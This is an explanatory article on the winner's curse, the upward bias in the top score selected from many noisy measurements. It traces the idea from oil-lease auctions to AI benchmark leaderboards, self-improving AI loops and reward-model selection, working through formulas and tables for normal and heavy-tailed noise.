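# The winner's curse when the best of many noisily measured research results is selected

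## Why the best of many noisy results looks better than it is

When people measure several things imperfectly and pick the one with the highest score, its true value tends to be lower than that score. This is called the winner's curse, and it misleads anyone who takes the score at face value. Petroleum engineers first described it in auctions for drilling rights. The same arithmetic applies to clinical trials, genetic studies, investment projects and the leaderboards that rank AI models.

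*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), an article on business decisions, gives a simple example. A decision maker has three options, each with a true value of zero, and an analyst estimates their values. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero over many repetitions, and the errors are independent draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of one. The decision maker takes the option with the highest estimate, which is 0.85 on average. The option is still worth zero, so the decision maker should expect to be disappointed by 0.85, even though every estimate was unbiased.

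We can check the 0.85 by hand. Two independent draws from this bell curve are 2/√π apart on average, or about 1.13. Three draws form three pairs, and the gaps within those pairs always add up to twice the distance from the lowest draw to the highest. That distance therefore averages 3 × 1.13 / 2, or about 1.69. Because the curve is symmetric around zero, the highest draw is on average half that distance above zero, or about 0.85.

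In research, the candidates are the competing results, models, methods or program versions. A candidate's true value is the average score it would get over unlimited repeated measurements under the same conditions. Noise is the part of a score that would change if the measurement were repeated. The measured score, which comes from one evaluation, is the true value plus noise. The overstatement is the selected candidate's measured score minus its true value. In the example, the overstatement averages 0.85.

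### How picking the largest creates the bias

The general proof is short. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out for students. Call the candidate with the highest measured score w, for winner, and the candidate with the highest true value b, for best. They may or may not be the same. Write m for measured scores and t for true values. Then

m(w) − t(w) ≥ m(w) − t(b) ≥ m(b) − t(b)

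The left inequality holds because no candidate has a higher true value than b, and the right one holds because no candidate has a higher measured score than w. Candidate b is fixed before any measurement, so its error averages zero over the noise, like that of any candidate named in advance. The overstatement of the winner, on the far left, therefore cannot average less than zero. The errors need not follow a bell curve or be independent; the argument requires only that noise can affect which candidate becomes w.

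Noise affects the choice less when the candidates' true values are further apart. The worst case is three equal options, where noise alone determines which one is chosen. Smith and Winkler also tried true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ. With Δ at one standard deviation of the noise, the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time and the overstatement averages 0.54. At two standard deviations, the figures are 92% and 0.21. These overstatements come from the correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) issued after a reader found an error in their simulation; the original article gave 0.22 and 0.05, which are much too low. Some overstatement remains even when the best option nearly always wins, because it is more likely to win when its own noise is favourable.

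Noise that all the results share inflates the winner's score less than independent noise does. Suppose two options have the same true value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate will be too high 75% of the time, and the winner's score will be too high by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors always move together, both estimates will be too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average overstatement is zero. This matters for AI tests because all the models usually answer the same questions. An easy batch of questions raises every model's score, so it doesn't help any particular model win.

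The winner's curse can affect even a single candidate if it is kept only when it scores better than the status quo. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, study AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep a change if it scores better than what it would replace. Suppose a proposed change really makes things worse by one standard deviation of the noise. Its measured effect is unbiased, but the system keeps the change only when the noise exceeds one standard deviation, and noise above that threshold averages about 1.53 standard deviations. When the system accepts the change, it therefore records an average gain of about 0.53 standard deviations, even though the change is harmful.

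Picking the top score is still reasonable. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, attributes the error to the naive estimate of what the choice will bring; the choice itself may be good. In the example with Δ at one standard deviation, taking the highest estimate finds the best option 73% of the time, compared with 33% for choosing at random. If all the scores are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the candidates, the top scorer is still the best choice, but its expected true value is lower than its score.

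Choosing the highest score can be a mistake when some scores are much noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a hypothetical example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labelled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest reads 60. Someone who chooses the box labelled 60 gets five fewer coins than the accurately labelled box holds.

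### From oil leases to decision analysis

Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell worked for the oil company Atlantic Richfield (Arco). According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, Arco had once won every lease it bid on in one sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and it wanted the three to prevent a repeat. They coined the term "winner's curse" in their 1971 article, "Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations".

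*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) retells the idea with several companies bidding for a tract worth about the same to each of them. Their experts' estimates are right on average but widely scattered. The company with the most optimistic expert tends to bid the most, so each company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued. The scatter was wide in the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled only $370 million.

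The survey *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* describes a heated debate among economists over whether oil companies failed to allow for the winner's curse in their bids. Thaler collects evidence on both sides. A 1983 study of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico found that 62% were dry and only 22% made a profit. A 1987 reanalysis with different assumptions about prices and discounting found that the firms would have made money, though 12 of the 18 main bidders would have done better with lower bids. The statistical effect itself was not in dispute. *On Competitive Bidding* built a formal model of the engineers' hypothesis and found that it held more generally than they had proposed.

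Thaler also distinguishes two meanings of the term. In the harsher one, the winner pays more than the prize is worth and loses money. In the milder one, which is the one that applies to research results, the prize is worth less than the winner estimated, but the winner may still profit.

Later work applied the idea outside auctions. In 1984 Harrison and March wrote about "postdecision surprise", the difference between what a chosen option delivers and what the decision maker had estimated. Smith and Winkler took up that notion in 2006 and gave the effect its second name, the optimizer's curse. Their decision maker has no rivals and chooses from a list of options using an imperfect estimate of each. They also proposed a Bayesian remedy, which combines each estimate with prior expectations before the decision maker chooses.

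### Why a bidder can escape and a score cannot

An auction bidder who understands the curse can avoid it by estimating what the tract is likely to be worth given that every rival valued it lower, and bidding accordingly. Thaler notes that the curse does not occur if all bidders are rational.

People find it hard to correct for the winner's curse. In one experiment that Thaler describes, students bid for jars worth $8 each. Their guesses of the value averaged only $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. In a related exercise about buying a company, only 5 of 69 business students learned the right answer over twenty rounds with feedback and real money. Construction managers did no better than students in the laboratory, although firms that repeatedly overbid in their actual business would soon go bankrupt. The experimenters attributed this to rules of thumb that managers learn on the job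 and that protect them only there.

Researchers are under much less of this pressure than bidders are. A team that reports the highest score on a test faces no penalty for the part that was luck, and teams usually report the score as measured. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, observe that organizations choose models, and funders judge progress, from leaderboard positions that often don't account for uncertainty. Hu and Tang point to the same habit in self-improving AI systems, which use the same score to decide which change to keep and to record progress. Careful studies do add a separate test, which is roughly equivalent to lowering the bid.

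### Where the noise in AI evaluation comes from

Xu and colleagues describe the problem for large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. A model's true value is its average score over all the tasks the test could have included, and its measured score is its average over the tasks in the test. Each measured score is an unbiased estimate of the true value, but selecting the model with the highest measured score introduces an upward bias.

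The choice of test items is the most familiar source of noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. Another equally good set of 100 questions would typically change either score by about 5, so the difference of 2 means very little. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant in a simple comparison. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over repeated attempts lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

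Repeated attempts matter because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one try and fail it on the next. Wang finds that in problem-by-problem comparisons this randomness usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports 20 runs of each of nine models on three mathematics tests, with only the random seed (the number that starts the random choices) changed. Scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points. On the smaller tests, one question is worth 2.5 to 3.3 points.

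Training has its own seed, which sets the model's starting state and often the order of its data. For *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers retrained a model, changing only the seed, and scored it on the same 1,000 questions. The results varied about twice as much as the ±3.4 points expected from the sampling of questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences among eight training runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and substantial differences even when the order of the data was fixed. Few people can measure this variation for the biggest models, because they would have to pay for the whole training run several times. *Signal and Noise* (2025) therefore proposes measuring the variation in score among the last few saved versions from a single run as a cheaper substitute.

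Grading can also add noise. Many tests now use one AI model to judge another's answers, and the judge can give different verdicts on the same answer. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of 29 tasks, found that a majority vote needed 11 repeated verdicts on average to reliably match the verdict of 50. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public administration, had its judge grade the same answers ten times. The resulting uncertainty was small compared with the gap between good and bad models, but about as large as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking, which matters when deciding which model came first.

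Prompt wording is another source of noise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) groups it with test items and repeated runs, as a source that averages out if the evaluator tries enough variants. But more runs at the same setting will not reduce the effect of the evaluator's choice of temperature (how freely the model varies its words) or scoring method. To reduce that effect, the evaluator has to try other settings.

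Whether each of these counts as noise depends on the claim. If a company offers one particular trained model, a lucky training run isn't noise, because the buyer gets the benefit. But the same luck is noise when a researcher claims that a training method is better, because the next person to use the method will not inherit it. Wang similarly argues that someone who cares only about specific problems, such as a famous open problem in mathematics, can ignore the noise from sampling questions, because they aren't drawing conclusions about a wider population.

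### Other reasons why results disappoint

Published scores can be too high for reasons other than the selection of a lucky winner. The model may have seen the test items during training. Its developers may have tuned it to one benchmark, so that it does well on that benchmark but not on similar tasks. The rival method may have been set up poorly. Or the gain may be real in small models but fade in large ones.

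Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found both of the last two in research on optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Developers of new optimizers had claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. Many of the twofold speedups came from comparison with a badly tuned AdamW. Compared with a well-tuned one, the best of the new optimizers trained models 1.4 times as fast at 0.1 billion parameters and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

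Repeating the measurement distinguishes these causes from the winner's curse. If the comparison with the badly tuned AdamW is run a hundred times, the new optimizer will keep winning by the same misleading margin. A model that has memorized the answers will keep getting them right. These errors come from flawed conditions, so by the definition above they are part of the true value under those conditions. The winner's curse goes away when someone measures the chosen candidate afresh under the same conditions. Fixing the other problems does not remove it. Xu and colleagues point out that keeping a benchmark private guards against tuning to it but leaves the selection effect in place.

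The separation is less clean in practice. When developers try many versions of a system on one benchmark and keep the best, its score will be partly due to luck on those particular questions and partly due to real skill at that kind of question. New questions of the same kind will reveal the luck, but it takes a different kind of test to show that the skill is narrow. A model that memorized the old questions will also score lower on new ones, so a drop does not by itself prove a winner's curse. The lower-ranked models can help distinguish the two explanations. Among models of equal ability, the highest scores reflect good luck and the lowest reflect bad luck, so on new questions the highest should fall and the lowest should rise, whereas memorization gives no reason for any score to rise.

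## How the overstatement grows with the number of competitors

In the example with three equally good candidates, the winner's score was too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the noise. This figure rises with more candidates, quickly at first and then very slowly. But a larger group also contains more good candidates, so part of the winner's higher score may be real.

### When all candidates are equally good

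Suppose n candidates have the same true value, and each measured score contains independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation e. The winner is then simply the candidate with the luckiest noise, and its overstatement averages

e × κ(n)

The expected-maximum factor κ(n) is the average value of the largest of n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The overstatement does not depend on the true value the results share, and it doubles when the noise doubles.

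The winner's noise is below some level v only if all n draws are below v, so the chance of this is F(v)ⁿ, where F(v) is the chance for a single draw. The mean of this distribution is κ(n). There appears to be no general formula for κ(n), according to *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls in a Bin* (2019), and the exact expression is already awkward for five candidates: 5/(2π^1.5) × arccos(−23/27), or about 1.16. In practice people compute κ(n) numerically. The table also gives √(2 ln n), a simpler expression that some papers use instead.

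| Candidates (n) | κ(n) | √(2 ln n) | Excess of √(2 ln n) over κ(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 | 75% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 39% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 11% |

The web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists κ for every n up to 200, and Grossmann computes the value for 1,000. For 10,000, a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives 3.86, compared with the exact 3.85.

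Each tenfold increase in the field adds less than the one before: 0.97, then 0.73, then 0.61. The first ten candidates already produce almost half of the overstatement that a thousand produce. This is because the normal distribution thins out so fast. One draw in 100 exceeds 2.33, one in 1,000 exceeds 3.09 and one in 10,000 exceeds 3.72, so a tenfold rarer piece of luck is only slightly larger. (Other distributions can behave very differently.)

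The slow growth helps anyone who has to guess n. Outsiders rarely know how many versions a team tried before it reported one. If the team tried 1,000 equally good versions and an outsider guesses 100, the estimated overstatement will be 23% too low. Guessing half the true noise would make the estimate 50% too low. Getting the noise right is therefore usually more important than counting the competitors exactly.

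The overstatement also becomes more predictable as the number of competitors grows. With ten equally good candidates, the winner's score exceeds its true value unless all ten measurements come out too low, which happens about once in a thousand times. According to the formula of Balakrishnan and colleagues, the standard deviation of the winner's noise falls from 0.59e with ten candidates to 0.35e with a thousand.

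### The simpler bound

The largest noise term is at most e√(2 ln n) on average. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) gives a short proof. In the proof, X₁, …, Xₙ are the noise terms, M is the largest of them, and δ is any positive number.

1. The average of M is at most (1/δ) × ln(average of exp(δM)), because the exponential function curves upward.
2. exp(δM) is one of the n terms exp(δXᵢ), all of which are positive, so it is at most their sum.
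3. Each of those terms averages exp(δ²e²/2), a standard fact about the normal distribution. The average of M is therefore at most (ln n)/δ + δe²/2.
4. Choosing δ = √(2 ln n)/e makes this as small as possible, and the result is e√(2 ln n).

None of these steps needs the noise terms to be independent, which is the bound's main advantage over κ(n). But the bound is loose when there are few candidates. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* calls it "hopelessly inaccurate in small samples", and it improves slowly as candidates are added. Even with 100 million, it would be about 7% too high. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper in probability theory, gives a correction term that lowers the value for 100 candidates from 3.03 to 2.56, close to the true 2.51.

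The bound also holds when the candidates have different true values. The winner's noise cannot exceed the largest noise among the candidates, so the average overstatement cannot exceed the average of that maximum. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) use this argument in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, a study of AI agents that rewrite the software around a language model. A single run of their 48-task test had noise of 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each series of experiments compared 10 to about 30 candidates, so the bound is 0.05 to 0.06. If the candidates were equally good, the exact factor would give an average overstatement of 0.035 to 0.047. Averaging four runs per candidate halves the noise and therefore both figures.

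For independent noise of equal size, the same argument shows that the overstatement is largest when the candidates are equally good, however many there are, because the winner then always has the largest noise. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves a related result for models that answer the same test questions. Real differences between the models can narrow the gap between the top score and the best model's true value, but never widen it.

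### When some candidates are really better

Now suppose the true values differ, following a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the noise is independent of them. Hu and Tang give the formulas for this case, which take three steps to derive.

A measured score is a true value plus noise, so its variance is s² + e². The highest of n measured scores is therefore above the average of the field by

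measured lead = κ(n) × √(s² + e²)

The next step is to ask how much of that lead is real. The share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences is the reliability, s²/(s² + e²). With normal distributions, a candidate that scores x points above the average has a true value that is, on average, x times the reliability above it. This also applies to the winner. A candidate wins because of the measured scores alone, and once we know its own score, the other candidates' scores carry no further information about its true value. Multiplying the measured lead by the reliability gives

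true lead = κ(n) × s² / √(s² + e²)

The overstatement is the difference between the two:

overstatement = κ(n) × e² / √(s² + e²)

If s is zero, the overstatement is e × κ(n), as before. If e is zero, there is no overstatement and the whole lead is real.

For example, suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 1 point and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. Noise of that size is typical for a model that gets about half the questions right on a 600-question test.

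| Candidates | Measured lead | True lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |
| 1,000 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 |
| 10,000 | 8.61 | 1.72 | 6.89 |

The overstatement and the true lead both grow with the number of candidates. The overstatement is always e²/(s² + e²) of the measured lead, or 80% here, because κ(n) multiplies both quantities and cancels in the ratio. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds 1.64 points to the measured lead, of which 0.33 are real. In this model, a larger field therefore yields a better winner on average, and luck accounts for the same share of its lead. That share is constant because the distributions are normal, and it can vary with the number of candidates if the tails are heavier.

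Animal breeders have long used the same relationship to predict how much better the offspring will be when they breed the animals that score highest on a trait. The breeder's equation multiplies the parents' measured lead by the heritability, which plays the same role as reliability does here.

Lengthening the test can improve the selection with far fewer questions than enlarging the field. Suppose the evaluator keeps 100 candidates but tests each on 2,400 questions instead of 600, which halves the noise to 1 point. The true lead rises from 1.12 to 1.77 points, slightly more than 10,000 candidates achieve on the shorter test. The longer test requires four times as many questions in total, while the larger field requires a hundred times as many. The overstatement falls to 1.77 points with the longer test but rises to 6.89 with the larger field.

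Lu and Smits (2026) prove in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* that if a selector always takes the same fraction of candidates, scaling down the noise never lowers the average true value of those selected. The result holds for any distribution of true values and errors, not just the normal distribution, even when the two are related.

### Leads over an existing method

The 80% in the example is a share of the winner's lead over the average candidate. Researchers more often report a gain over an existing method, and the share of that gain does vary with the number of candidates.

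Suppose the existing method is 1 point better than the average candidate and has been measured thoroughly enough that its score has no noise. On average, the best of 10 candidates then appears to beat it by 2.44 points but is really 0.31 points worse. The best of 100 appears to gain 4.61 points but really gains 0.12, so 97% of the reported gain is overstatement. With 1,000 candidates, the reported gain is 6.25 points and the real gain is 0.45, so 93% is overstatement. The winner is a real improvement on average only when there are about 50 or more candidates. When most candidates are worse than the existing method, a small search can therefore select a worse method on average where a large search would select a better one, even though the large search overstates its result by more points.

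If the existing method is instead 1 point worse than the average candidate, the overstatement is 68% of the reported gain with 100 candidates and 70% with 1,000. The share approaches 80% from either side as the number of candidates grows, because the fixed distance between the existing method and the average candidate shrinks relative to the reported gain.

### Noise that all candidates share

The formulas above assume that each candidate's noise is independent. When all the models answer the same questions, they share part of the noise, and this part doesn't affect which model wins. If the shared part averages zero, it adds nothing to the expected overstatement. Hu and Tang therefore separate the two parts. Only the noise that differs between candidates belongs in the formulas.

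Suppose that in the example, with noise of 2 points and 100 candidates, half of the noise variance is common to all candidates. The overstatement is then 2.90 points instead of 4.49, and the true lead is 1.45 points instead of 1.12. Putting the usual error bar of a single model's score into the formula would therefore overestimate the winner's curse by more than half. The right noise figure comes from comparing the models question by question.

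If the candidates are equally good and a share ρ of the noise variance is common to all of them, the overstatement is e√(1 − ρ) × κ(n). When three-quarters of the noise variance is common, the overstatement is half what it would be if none were.

Common noise still affects any single report. In the example, it has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so it could easily make the winner's score a point or two too high or too low. This matters if someone compares the score with one from a different set of questions. The error is equally likely to go either way, so it is not part of the winner's curse.

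The error in a comparison doesn't average zero when the baseline is a method that won an earlier contest on the same questions. Luck in that contest probably left the method's score too high, which reduces every challenger's measured advantage over it. Hu and Tang therefore limit their formulas to fresh questions.

### Candidates with more noise win too often

Some research teams measure less carefully than others, for example by reporting a single training run instead of the average of ten. When many teams compete, a less careful team is more likely to get the top score than a more careful one whose method is equally good.

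In an extreme case, ten candidates have the same true value and only one has a noisy score. That candidate comes first whenever its noise is positive, which is half the time, compared with one time in ten if the winner were picked at random. When it wins, its score is too high by 0.80e on average. Even if its true value is e lower than the others', it still wins 16% of the time.

Candidates measured with more noise are heavily overrepresented near the top of a large field. Suppose two groups of candidates have true values with the same average and a standard deviation of 1 point, but the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1 point in one group and 2 in the other. In the noisier group, 3.7% of candidates score at least 4 points above the average, compared with 0.23% in the other, a ratio of about 16 to 1. Among candidates who score exactly 4 points above the average, the true lead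 averages 2 points in the quieter group and only 0.8 in the noisier one. The top scorer may therefore be the wrong choice. Smith and Winkler's 2006 article allows for this, and Gelman notes that it treats options with different levels of uncertainty.

Unequal noise also affects how credit is divided among product groups. In *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, Kessler studied Amazon's experiments on new features, which had different levels of noise. After a correction based on each experiment's noise, one product group's share of the total estimated benefit rose by around 40%, and another's fell by around half.

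Lu and Smits show, however, that when candidates only have to clear a fixed and lenient bar, more noise can raise the average true value of those who pass, because it also knocks out many candidates just above the bar. If the noise is independent of the true values and both are normally distributed, this requires a bar that about 80% or more of candidates would pass without noise, which is far more lenient than selecting the best of many research results.

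### An acceptance threshold adds bias even with one candidate

In the extreme case, the tenth candidate had to beat a fixed score. A change to a self-improving system faces a similar test if the system keeps it only when it beats the current version. Marks (2013) called the resulting bias the "satisficer's curse", because a satisficer is a person who takes any option that is good enough.

Its size follows from the average of a normal distribution above a cut-off. Suppose a change has true value t, its measurement has noise e, and the threshold is k. The change passes only if its noise, in standard deviations, exceeds a = (k − t)/e. The average overstatement of a change that passes is

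e × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a))

where φ(a) is the height of the standard normal curve at a, and 1 − Φ(a) is the probability of a draw above a.

The harmful change in the earlier example has a true value of −e and the threshold is zero, so a equals 1. The height of the curve at 1 is 0.242 and the probability is 0.159, which gives the overstatement of 1.53e. The next table applies the same formula to other true values.

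| True value | Chance of acceptance | Average recorded gain if accepted | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2e | 2% | 0.37e | 2.37e |
| −e | 16% | 0.53e | 1.53e |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80e | 0.80e |
| +e | 84% | 1.29e | 0.29e |
| +2e | 98% | 2.06e | 0.06e |

Bad changes that are accepted have similar recorded gains. If a worthless change and one that does harm of 2e are both accepted, their recorded gains differ by only 0.43e on average. The bias almost disappears for clearly good changes, because they would have been accepted with almost any noise.

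Raising the threshold rejects more bad changes but increases the overstatement of any given change that passes. Journals often apply such a threshold by favouring statistically significant results, which conventionally means estimates at least about 1.96 standard deviations from zero. Van Zwet and Cator (2020) prove in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* that the relative overstatement falls as a study's power rises, where power is the chance that the study detects the effect. By the formula above, a true effect of e has a 17% chance of passing as a significant gain, and the estimates that pass are on average about two and a half times the true effect. A true effect of 2.8e passes 80% of the time, and the estimates that pass are on average 13% too large.

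A threshold offers less protection as the number of attempts grows. A change worth −e has a 16% chance of passing, but a team that tests ten such changes has an 82% chance that at least one passes. With 100 changes, at least one is practically certain to pass, and the best one shows a gain of 1.51e on average. The threshold then makes almost no difference, and the overstatement is the 2.51e that comes from picking the best of 100 equally good candidates.

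The harm can also build up when a system keeps testing changes one after another. Hu and Tang calculate what happens when every proposed change makes the current version worse by the same amount, e, and the system scores each one on fresh questions. After 100 proposals, the system will have accepted about 16. Its recorded gains will total about 8e, while its true performance will have fallen by about 16e.

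## How heavy tails change the overstatement

In the last section, the overstatement grew slowly with the number of candidates because very large values are extremely rare in a normal distribution. A heavier tail makes such values more common. The effect on the winner's curse depends on whether the noise or the true values have the heavy tail. Heavy-tailed noise increases the overstatement and can leave the top scorer no better than a candidate picked at random. If only the true values are heavy-tailed, the very highest scores are almost accurate.

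Heavy-tailed true values and heavy-tailed noise are easy to confuse, because both produce a few scores far above the rest. An extreme score can come from an extreme true value, extreme noise or some of each. The most likely explanation is the one that produces scores that high most often.

### Heavy-tailed noise when all candidates are equally good

If all candidates have the same true value, the overstatement is the largest noise value among them. The table shows the average of this largest value for three kinds of noise, in standard deviations above the mean. In an exponential distribution, the probability of exceeding x falls by the same factor each time x increases by one unit. In a Pareto distribution with tail index α, that probability is proportional to x^(−α). With α = 3, doubling x therefore makes the probability eight times smaller, however large x is.

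| Candidates (n) | Normal | Exponential | Pareto, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 13.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 32.0 |

A rough argument gives the growth laws. The largest of n draws tends to lie near the level that one draw in n exceeds. For a normal distribution, the probability of exceeding x falls roughly as exp(−x²/2), and setting this equal to 1/n gives x = √(2 ln n). For an exponential distribution, the probability is exp(−x), which gives x = ln n. For a Pareto distribution, it is x^(−α), which gives x = n^(1/α). Each tenfold increase in n therefore adds less than the last to the overstatement under normal noise, and always adds about 2.3 under exponential noise. Under Pareto noise with α = 3, it multiplies the overstatement by about 2.15 when n is large.

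With ten candidates the choice of distribution hardly matters. The Pareto figure is even lower than the exponential one, because much of the Pareto distribution's variance comes from rare values that ten draws usually miss.

When there are many candidates, however, their number matters much more. An outsider who guesses 100 candidates when there were 1,000 will underestimate the overstatement by 23% if the noise is normal, 35% if it is exponential, and 60% if it is Pareto.

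The overstatement also becomes harder to predict. With 1,000 candidates, the standard deviation of the winner's noise is 0.35 for normal noise, 1.3 for exponential noise and 10.6 for Pareto noise. With Pareto noise, the overstatement averages 13.9, but it is below 11.3 in half of all contests and several times the average in a few.

### When higher scores stop identifying better candidates

Now suppose that half the candidates have a true value of 0 and half have a true value of 1, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If a candidate scores s, its noise must have been s − 1 if it is good and s if it is bad. Both kinds are equally common, so the odds that it is good are

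p(s − 1) / p(s)

where p(x) is the height of the noise's probability curve at x.

For normal noise the odds are exp(s − ½), which grows without limit as s increases. For Laplace noise, which consists of two exponential distributions back to back, the odds are exp(√2), or about 4.1, at every score above 1. Student-t noise with three degrees of freedom has a bell-shaped curve with tails that thin out like those of a Pareto distribution with index 3. For this noise the odds are ((1 + s²) / (1 + (s − 1)²))², which approaches 1 as s grows.

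| Score | Chance the candidate is good: normal | Laplace | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 80% | 86% |
| 3 | 92% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 70% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 80% | 60% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 80% | 52% |

With Student-t noise, a score of 2 is better evidence of a good candidate than a score of 10. A larger search produces higher top scores, so at some point adding candidates makes the average winner worse.

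Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove the general version. They assume that the true values have an upper limit and that the noise is independent of them. What matters is how steeply the logarithm of the noise's probability curve falls at extreme values:

- If it keeps getting steeper, as with normal noise, the winner's true value approaches the maximum.
- If the steepness settles at a constant, as with Laplace noise, the winner's true value levels off somewhere between the average and the maximum.
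- If the steepness shrinks to zero, as with Student-t or Pareto noise, the winner's true value returns to the average of all candidates.

In all three cases, the winner's score keeps growing as more candidates are measured, but its true value cannot exceed the maximum, so the overstatement grows without limit even when the noise is normal. The cases differ in whether the search still finds a good candidate.

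Under normal noise, the true value of the selected candidate approaches the maximum slowly as the search grows. If the true values are spread evenly over a range, going from a thousand candidates to a million closes only about 30% of the remaining distance. Under heavy-tailed noise, the search has a best size, which can be small. For candidates that are equally likely to be good or bad, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best number to search is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three and 22 to 24 with five. The size of the noise has little effect on this number.

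They also ran simulations in 162 settings, combining nine kinds of noise, three distributions of true values and six levels of correlation between scores and true values. Each setting had 20,000 sets of 512 candidates. In the 54 settings where the true values were spread evenly, the results matched the theory. With normal noise, the winner's true value kept rising as the number of candidates grew to 512. With Laplace noise, it never clearly fell. With Student-t noise of 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, it rose and then fell at all six levels of correlation.

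A better test delayed the decline and made it smaller. With 2.5 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.5, the best search size was 12 candidates, and the winner's true value had fallen by 0.50 standard deviations at 512 candidates. At a correlation of 0.95, the best size was 32 and the fall was 0.30. With 30 degrees of freedom, the winner's true value was still rising at 512 candidates, although the theorem implies that it must eventually fall, so researchers who run only moderate searches may never notice that their noise has a heavy tail.

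*Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (Li, 2026) shows that the winner's true value can plateau even when true values have no upper limit. If true values are normally distributed with standard deviation s, and the noise is Gumbel, which has an exponential upper tail, with scale b, the winner's true lead over the average candidate approaches s²/b as the number of candidates grows. In the last section's example, the true values had a standard deviation of 1 point and the noise had one of 2 points. If that noise were Gumbel, the true lead would never exceed 0.64 points. With normal noise of the same size, the lead is already 0.69 points with ten candidates and 1.45 with 1,000. Under Gumbel noise, once there are many candidates, each further tenfold increase in their number adds about 3.6 points to the winner's score but almost nothing to its true value.

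An earlier result comes from research on training language models with human feedback, where a reward model, a second AI model that predicts people's preferences, scores answers with some error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how the average true quality of answers that score above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and true quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of the answers that pass returns to the average of all answers. This happens because the probability of a large error falls so slowly near a high threshold that a moderately better answer is hardly more likely to pass. If the error's tail thins faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the answers that pass rises without limit.

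Li points out that this result is about thresholds and doesn't by itself cover choosing the best of n. Gui and colleagues prove the best-of-n case for true values with an upper limit.

### When worse candidates have noisier scores

All of these results require the noise to be independent of the true value. Without that condition, selection can fail even when the noise is normal. Suppose good candidates have a true value of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, while bad candidates have a true value of 0 and noise with a standard deviation of 2, and both kinds are equally common. Among candidates that score 2, 67% are good. The share falls to 45% at a score of 3, 14% at 4 and 1.5% at 5. Very high scores almost always come from bad candidates because they require large errors, which are much more common in the noisier group.

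Gui and colleagues prove that as the number of candidates grows, the winner's true value approaches whichever true value is measured with the most noise. If that value is below average, choosing the winner eventually does worse than choosing at random. This happens because the logarithm of the normal curve contains the term −s²/(2e²), where s is the score and e is the standard deviation of the noise. At high scores, this term outweighs the effect of the true value, which grows only in proportion to s.

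In six further simulated settings, the worst candidates had about seven times as much noise as the best. In four of these settings, the winner's true value peaked and then fell, by 1.94 standard deviations in the most extreme case. Because the best possible candidate there was only 1.73 standard deviations above average, a fall that large left the winner below average. In one of the four, the scores still ranked the candidates fairly well overall, with a rank accuracy of 0.83, so an evaluator who checked only the overall ranking could easily have missed the fall in the winner's true value.

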